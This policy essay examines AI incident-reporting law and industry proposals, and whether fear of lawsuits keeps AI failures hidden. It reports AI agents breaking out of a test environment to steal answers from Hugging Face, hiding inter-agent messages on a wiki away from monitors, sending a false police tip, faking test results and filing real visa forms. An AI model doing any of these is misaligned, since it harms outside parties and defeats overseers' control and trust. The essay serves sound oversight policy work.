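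The fourth category has no injury requirement, so it is the only one that could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

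Arnold and Llerena expect the requirement of increased catastrophic risk to be the hardest to meet. The damage was limited, and most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. Their view may be too generous to developers, because the statutes list unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and these agents did both. But the harm would still have to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a theft of test answers is weak evidence that it would.

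California officials said that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

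Breach laws also leave a lot to a company's judgement, but New Jersey at least requires a written record of a decision not to notify. SB 53 doesn't require this of developers. A developer may also need to investigate whether its model was deceptive or how much the risk has grown. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information.

Even a compulsory report might have added little to what OpenAI volunteered. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's public summary left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A report with only a date and a short description would not answer them. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to investigate and to set more detailed requirements.

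California eventually used other powers to pursue the matter. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). Such powers can obtain far more than a paragraph of information, but the state used them after the incident had become public.

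OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable under the AI Act but warn that future ones may not be. One gap, identified by The Next Web, is that the reporting duty begins once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), also requires an actual consequence, such as serious harm to property. GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share its lessons with the rest of the industry.

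### Where the template fits

In another incident in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The breach template suits this case much better. The police held false information without knowing where it came from, and only Anthropic could tell them. Once told, they could, for example, discard the tip and check whether any officer had relied on it. This meets Verstraete and Zarsky's standard that the recipient of a breach notice should be able to act on it. Neither an anonymised warning to other AI developers nor a confidential report that an emergency office did not pass on would have helped the police.

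The state AI laws would not have required Anthropic to contact the police. A false tip that injures nobody falls outside the first three categories, and there is no sign that the model was deceiving its own developer, as the fourth would require. A law that copied the breach template more closely could fill this gap by requiring a developer to notify any outside person or organisation that its model had deceived or intruded on. Breach laws put the duty to notify on the organisation that was breached, but this law would have to put it on the developer, since the police had not suffered a data breach and had nobody else to notify.

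However, even a 72-hour deadline running from discovery could have saved only days. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. Such a deadline also gives companies no reason to look harder for incidents, because they have to report only the ones they discover.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, was slow to detect an incident. Earlier in 2026, its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports that existing monitoring missed this activity and outside researchers found it. OpenAI confirmed the incident in September and filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it had received the report.

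GovAI recommends two measures that address this more directly than a deadline does. Better attribution of agents would help outsiders identify which developer's system they were dealing with, so the police might have been able to contact Anthropic first. Rules on what data developers must preserve would make it easier to reconstruct an incident that surfaces months later.

### Near misses and internal testing

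The Hugging Face intrusion had precursors. A few months earlier, according to Arnold and Llerena, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In the example they give, a model told to update a web app faked a screenshot of the result, but no outside company was harmed. METR published its findings, but nobody had to report similar behaviour found inside a developer. Aviation was in a similar position before TWA Flight 514, when an airline could know about a hazard without other airlines hearing of it.

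In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. An event qualifies even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider manipulated the agent into acting, for example by hiding instructions in text that it read.

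In a breach, information or a computer system is the target, but in a control incident as defined here, the AI system is the source of the problem, so the developer has most of the relevant information. The Hugging Face intrusion would meet this definition without any need to count injuries or prove deception. So would an incident that Anthropic itself reported to the government, in which a model filled out 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them.

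The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies. They should keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes, and strengthen controls before restarting a system. This is much closer to safety learning than anything in the state laws, because an engineer at another company would learn more from a root-cause analysis than from a date and a summary.

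But the guidance is voluntary, and most large railroads stayed out of a voluntary system even though it promised confidentiality. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further in October. It said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building that process. It isn't clear what legal penalty a company would face for ignoring the instruction, since Merken and Scarcella found in September that there was no broad federal requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour.

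GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and a duty to report every result would produce so many reports that the serious cases would be hard to find. The state laws exclude tests designed to elicit deception, which seems sensible if the model stays within the test.

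Arnold and Llerena offer a way to manage the rest. Developers would report the most severe incidents quickly and send periodic reports on less urgent ones, which they could combine and anonymise. If an incident still needed attention, the developer could send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem. Developers would report incidents that would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour and failed safeguards would be good candidates, and developers could stop reporting a type of event once people understood it well. This test is better for safety learning than a count of injuries, but it is vaguer, which is a problem for companies that could be fined, so regulators would have to turn it into specific rules.

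A bill in Congress would make some of this compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and would override the incident-reporting rules in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of the four triggers for reporting require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer outside a test designed to elicit it, and loss of control of a model. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify as loss of control, although the bill could define that term more clearly.

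The bill would require reports to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, leaving other details to later regulations. It would give the Commerce Department official who receives the reports no power to demand documents or testimony about them. Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-September, when Merken and Scarcella found no federal law aimed specifically at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

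## Whether fear of blame and lawsuits keeps AI failures hidden

A company can keep a failure hidden by not looking for it, by looking but putting nothing in writing, or by writing an account that no outsider sees. A reporting law directly affects only the third, and a strict one might give companies a reason not to look. There is much stronger evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies put in writing than that it stops them from looking, though people often blame it for all three.

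### Looking for failures

If a law requires developers to report the dangers that their risk assessments reveal but sets no minimum standard for those assessments, a developer can reduce what it must report by testing less. Arnold and Llerena warn about this and want such laws to include minimum requirements. They also favor periodic reports, partly because, as METR has argued, tying assessments to a model's release encourages companies to rush them.

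The claim that fear of blame and lawsuits keeps AI failures hidden is an argument about incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI companies. The nearest evidence comes from cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others.

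Companies commission audits and practice attacks to find weaknesses in their security. US courts rarely keep the resulting documents from people who later sue, so if fear of lawsuits stops companies from looking for problems, it should stop them from commissioning this work. Most interviewees thought the danger that it would was more theoretical than real, because preventing a breach was worth far more than keeping an awkward audit out of court. But lawyers did tone down the audits, and one told a security firm to leave a damning assessment in draft.

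This may not carry over fully to AI. A hacked company suffers much of the damage itself, which gives it a strong reason to look for weaknesses. When a developer's AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, much of the harm falls on that other party. Lawsuits are one way to make the developer pay for that harm, so a shield against them could reduce the developer's incentive to look for weaknesses, even though it also removes a reason to avoid looking.

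### Writing them down

People who sue a company in the United States can demand relevant documents from it before trial, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule covers material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. These protections can also cover a security firm's report on a breach if the firm is helping the lawyer rather than the business. Lawyers therefore control the investigation after a breach. Several lawyers prefer a security firm that has never worked for the client, because a judge is more likely to believe that the firm's work has a legal purpose.

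A 2020 ruling against Capital One made lawyers doubt that breach reports would be protected from disclosure in lawsuits, and many responded by making sure that no report existed. None of the 23 lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. One lawyer said, "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one.'" One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases.

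Lawyers also edit the reports that do get written. One lawyer forbids adjectives and adverbs. Lawyers worry about recommendations too. If a report recommends nine fixes, the client makes three, and one of the other six would have prevented the next breach, the report becomes evidence of negligence.

Oral briefings are a poor substitute for written reports. An investigator can't usefully read out 7,000 network addresses for a client to block, and employees who join later have no report to consult. IT staff also lose a document they could have used to argue for a bigger budget. Companies with very poor security have the most to learn from a breach, but their lawyers are among the least willing to commission a report.

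Interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and they sent every participant a summary to check. Still, the lawyers were describing their own advice, and investigators who disliked that advice described it in much the same way, so the practice clearly exists.

The fear of lawsuits seems greater than the risk warrants. Most cyber incidents don't lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms stress the risk because doing so keeps them in charge of the response. If so, modest legal protection may not change much, because the firms' advice isn't closely tied to the actual risk.

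Near misses may be easier to document than failures that affect people. One lawyer commissions a full report only when a breach has affected nobody, because outsiders are then unlikely to ask for it. If lawyers for AI companies do the same, engineers could write quite freely about failures that stayed inside the company.

AI agents also generate records without a lawyer having to commission them. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. Their suggestions include the tools the agent used, what it read from memory and how much autonomy it had. They note that such a report might help reproduce the incident, audit the company or settle liability in court. EU law requires companies to keep some AI systems' logs for at least six months, which may be too short if an attack develops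 slowly.

But a log mainly records what the agent did. Someone still has to write down why the safeguards failed and whether anyone had raised concerns, and a cautious lawyer would not want that written down. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what engineers knew, and when, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a similar failure.

The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. The companies' lawyers must therefore assume that an enforcement agency could read what the engineers write, although the subpoenas don't show that voluntary disclosures led to the investigation.

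### Telling outsiders

People in medicine have argued for decades about whether lawsuits keep errors hidden. In a survey covered by California Healthline's *Doctors Believe Fear of Malpractice Lawsuits Is Deterrent to Medical Error Reporting*, physicians said fear of being sued was a barrier to reporting. But people aren't always right about their own motives, and a comparison between countries offers evidence against their view.

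Canadian doctors were just as reluctant as American ones to admit mistakes, even though patients who sue in Canada face strict caps on some damages and have to pay the doctor's legal bills if they lose. This finding comes from research by the physician Thomas Gallagher, which the Center for Justice & Democracy summarises in *Fear of Litigation Is Not Why Doctors Fail to Report Errors*. Doctors' estimates of their chance of being sued made no difference either, and Gallagher attributed their reluctance to the culture of medicine. The Center is an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, so it has a stake in this conclusion. The research was also about telling patients about mistakes, which is different from reporting them to a hospital.

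Garbutt, Waterman and colleagues surveyed 1,082 US physicians about reporting errors to their hospitals. Most were willing to report harmful errors and near misses, but they found the reporting systems inadequate and relied on informal conversations with colleagues, a problem that legal protection alone would not have fixed.

Unclear rules can also discourage companies from reporting failures. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package repository, and Bastians and Herbosch think uncertainty about the scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. Fear and uncertainty are hard to separate, because a company that fears the consequences of reporting has a reason to read an unclear law narrowly.

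The breach interviews suggest that companies' cooperation depends on how a regulator behaves as well as how much power it has. One lawyer always complied with requests from the SEC, because the client would have to deal with it again. Many interviewees thought it pointless to cooperate with the FTC, which they expected either to lack the staff for a case or to punish the company however helpful it had been. A state insurance regulator could usually get what it wanted from companies it licensed, since it could threaten their licences. Enforcement can therefore get companies to share information, provided that cooperating earns them better treatment. Arnold and Llerena say that AI developers currently face the opposite incentive, because companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

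Reporting might still help a company in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national AI incident database, argues this in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A company that is sued has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents and improving is evidence that it did. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that reporting could lead to lawsuits.

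Both could be right, depending on what the company does next. A report shows care if the company went on to fix the fault, but if the company ignored it, the report raises the nine-fixes problem. This gives a company a good reason to make repairs once it has a report, but a weaker reason to write one, since it doesn't yet know what it will manage to fix.

Careful developers have another reason to want incident reporting. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible.

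### What a legal shield could cover

Immunity for any company that reports would be the simplest answer to fear, but it could leave the people an AI model harmed with nobody to hold responsible. ASRS offers much narrower protection, since its waiver spares a pilot from FAA penalties but doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

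It would also be difficult to pass. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, thinks lawmakers and voters would resist such an offer after the summer's series of agent escapes. Flores adds that air traffic controllers can see what a pilot does without waiting for a report, while an AI overseer must rely much more on what companies volunteer. That reliance makes reports more valuable, but it also means that a company could win immunity for serious failures that the overseer cannot independently check.

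A narrower legal protection would cover the investigation but leave the company liable for the failure. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege for internal discussions and written reports after a breach, whether or not a lawyer takes part. The company would keep the privilege even if it shared the documents with an insurer or regulator. In exchange, it would have to publish standardised facts about the breach, which plaintiffs and regulators could use. Audits from before the breach would get no new protection, since the interviews gave little sign that fear of lawsuits stops companies from doing them.

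They also suggest a rule of evidence modelled on the one for repairs made after an accident. If someone falls on a company's stairs and the company then adds a handrail, the injured person generally can't use the handrail to prove negligence. A similar rule would let a developer strengthen its controls after an incident without the change counting as an admission of fault.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, this would let OpenAI's engineers write frankly that a test environment was badly built. Hugging Face could not use their analysis in a lawsuit, but it could still use the agents' logs and any earlier warnings. Deciding which documents came "before the incident" would be harder than in an ordinary breach, because the incident happened during the test itself.

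Two existing laws also combine mandatory reporting with legal protection. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in sectors such as energy, finance and healthcare to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation workers to report specified safety events, also within 72 hours, and limits how employers and governments can use the reports.

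| Protection | What it shields | From whom | What stays punishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege proposed by Schwarcz and colleagues | Reports and discussions after a breach | Plaintiffs and others who demand documents in a lawsuit | Poor security, proved from earlier documents and the published facts |
| CIRCIA | The report to CISA and documents written solely to prepare it | Courts, and in most cases regulators that learn of the incident only from the report | The failure itself, proved from other records; failure to report |
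| EU Regulation 376/2014 | People who report or whom a report names; information in the report | Employers and public authorities | Wilful misconduct, serious disregard of an obvious risk, and crimes under national law |

CIRCIA's duties depend on a final rule from CISA. The agency planned to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It was still pending on 4 September, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) said it might finally be taking shape. The law concerns attacks that a company suffers, so for most AI incidents it serves only as an example of how reporting could work.

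Schwarcz and colleagues doubt that its protections go far enough. The protections do little to encourage companies to share information with insurers or business partners, and they depend on a company having already investigated properly and written down what it found. Protecting a report is of little use if a lawyer has prevented the analysis it should be based on.

The aviation regulation addresses blame more directly. Authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they learned about only from a report, and an employer may not penalise the worker who reported it. An AI version could protect an engineer who reports a mistake while leaving the company liable to the people its model harmed. It would help less where the company, rather than the engineer, doesn't want to report the failure.

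Some proposals would protect the company too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports, alongside independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents. Pilots seem wise, given how little anyone knows about what would make AI companies more candid. One insurer in the breach interviews asked what went wrong only after paying a claim, so that the client would not fear losing the money. Clients and their lawyers often still held back, perhaps because the insurer could refuse to renew the policy.

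Using separate systems for learning and accountability, as Wei and Heim suggest, could also reduce the fear. Their example is a confidential system for industry alongside a public one where citizens' complaints could lead to audits. For this to work, the enforcement agency must not be able to demand everything the learning agency has received. One breach lawyer said that the FTC often asks for whatever a company has shared with other parts of government, which makes companies warier of sharing anything.

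### SAFE, an industry draft

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft combines confidential reporting for safety learning, modelled on ASRS, with deadlines like those in breach laws.

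Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the main duties. Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits an outside system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects something is wrong. They would also report certain near misses. A mistaken belief that the target was a simulation would not excuse a member from reporting. Members would have to:

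- notify affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate; and
- give an update on repairs within 90 days.

Cybersecurity Dive adds a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. These duties would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion without any argument about deception or catastrophic risk. They also inform more of the people who need to know than the state AI laws do, because the affected organisation is told first and other companies eventually receive the lessons.

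The draft offers almost no legal protection. Axios reports that it has no formal safe harbour, and TinyFish quotes its statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". Members would also preserve prompts and records of the agent's actions and permissions, all of which a plaintiff could request in discovery. The lack of protection is understandable, because an industry group can't grant immunity, but it leaves members with a detailed written record and no assurance about who will read it, which is the combination breach lawyers try hardest to avoid.

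The alliance is counting on cybersecurity's habit of sharing threat intelligence, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But threat intelligence mostly describes what attackers do, whereas a SAFE report would describe a member's own failure. Even threat intelligence is not always shared. One lawyer in the breach interviews had asked opposing lawyers for the technical traces an attacker left, and they refused. Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared, although their models caused the incidents that preceded it.

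Gabriel Accascina, the former UN official and pilot who wrote the CircleID article, supports the SAFE plan but thinks it lacks an equivalent of NASA. Accascina once flew through the edge of restricted airspace after another transmission drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and reported this to NASA's ASRS because NASA had no power to punish and no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE would instead be built around the participating organisations, with governments as "non-controlling observers".

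Under Accascina's rule for such a system, reports stay confidential but lessons become public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. If lessons stayed private, developers outside the membership would repeat mistakes that members already understand, much as surgeons kept using staplers whose malfunctions the FDA had recorded in a hidden database. OpenAI's account of the July escape would therefore stay private, but any developer could read how the agents got out of the test environment. OpenAI could correct errors and identify specific dangers in publishing the lesson, but it could not decide alone that the lesson was too risky to release.
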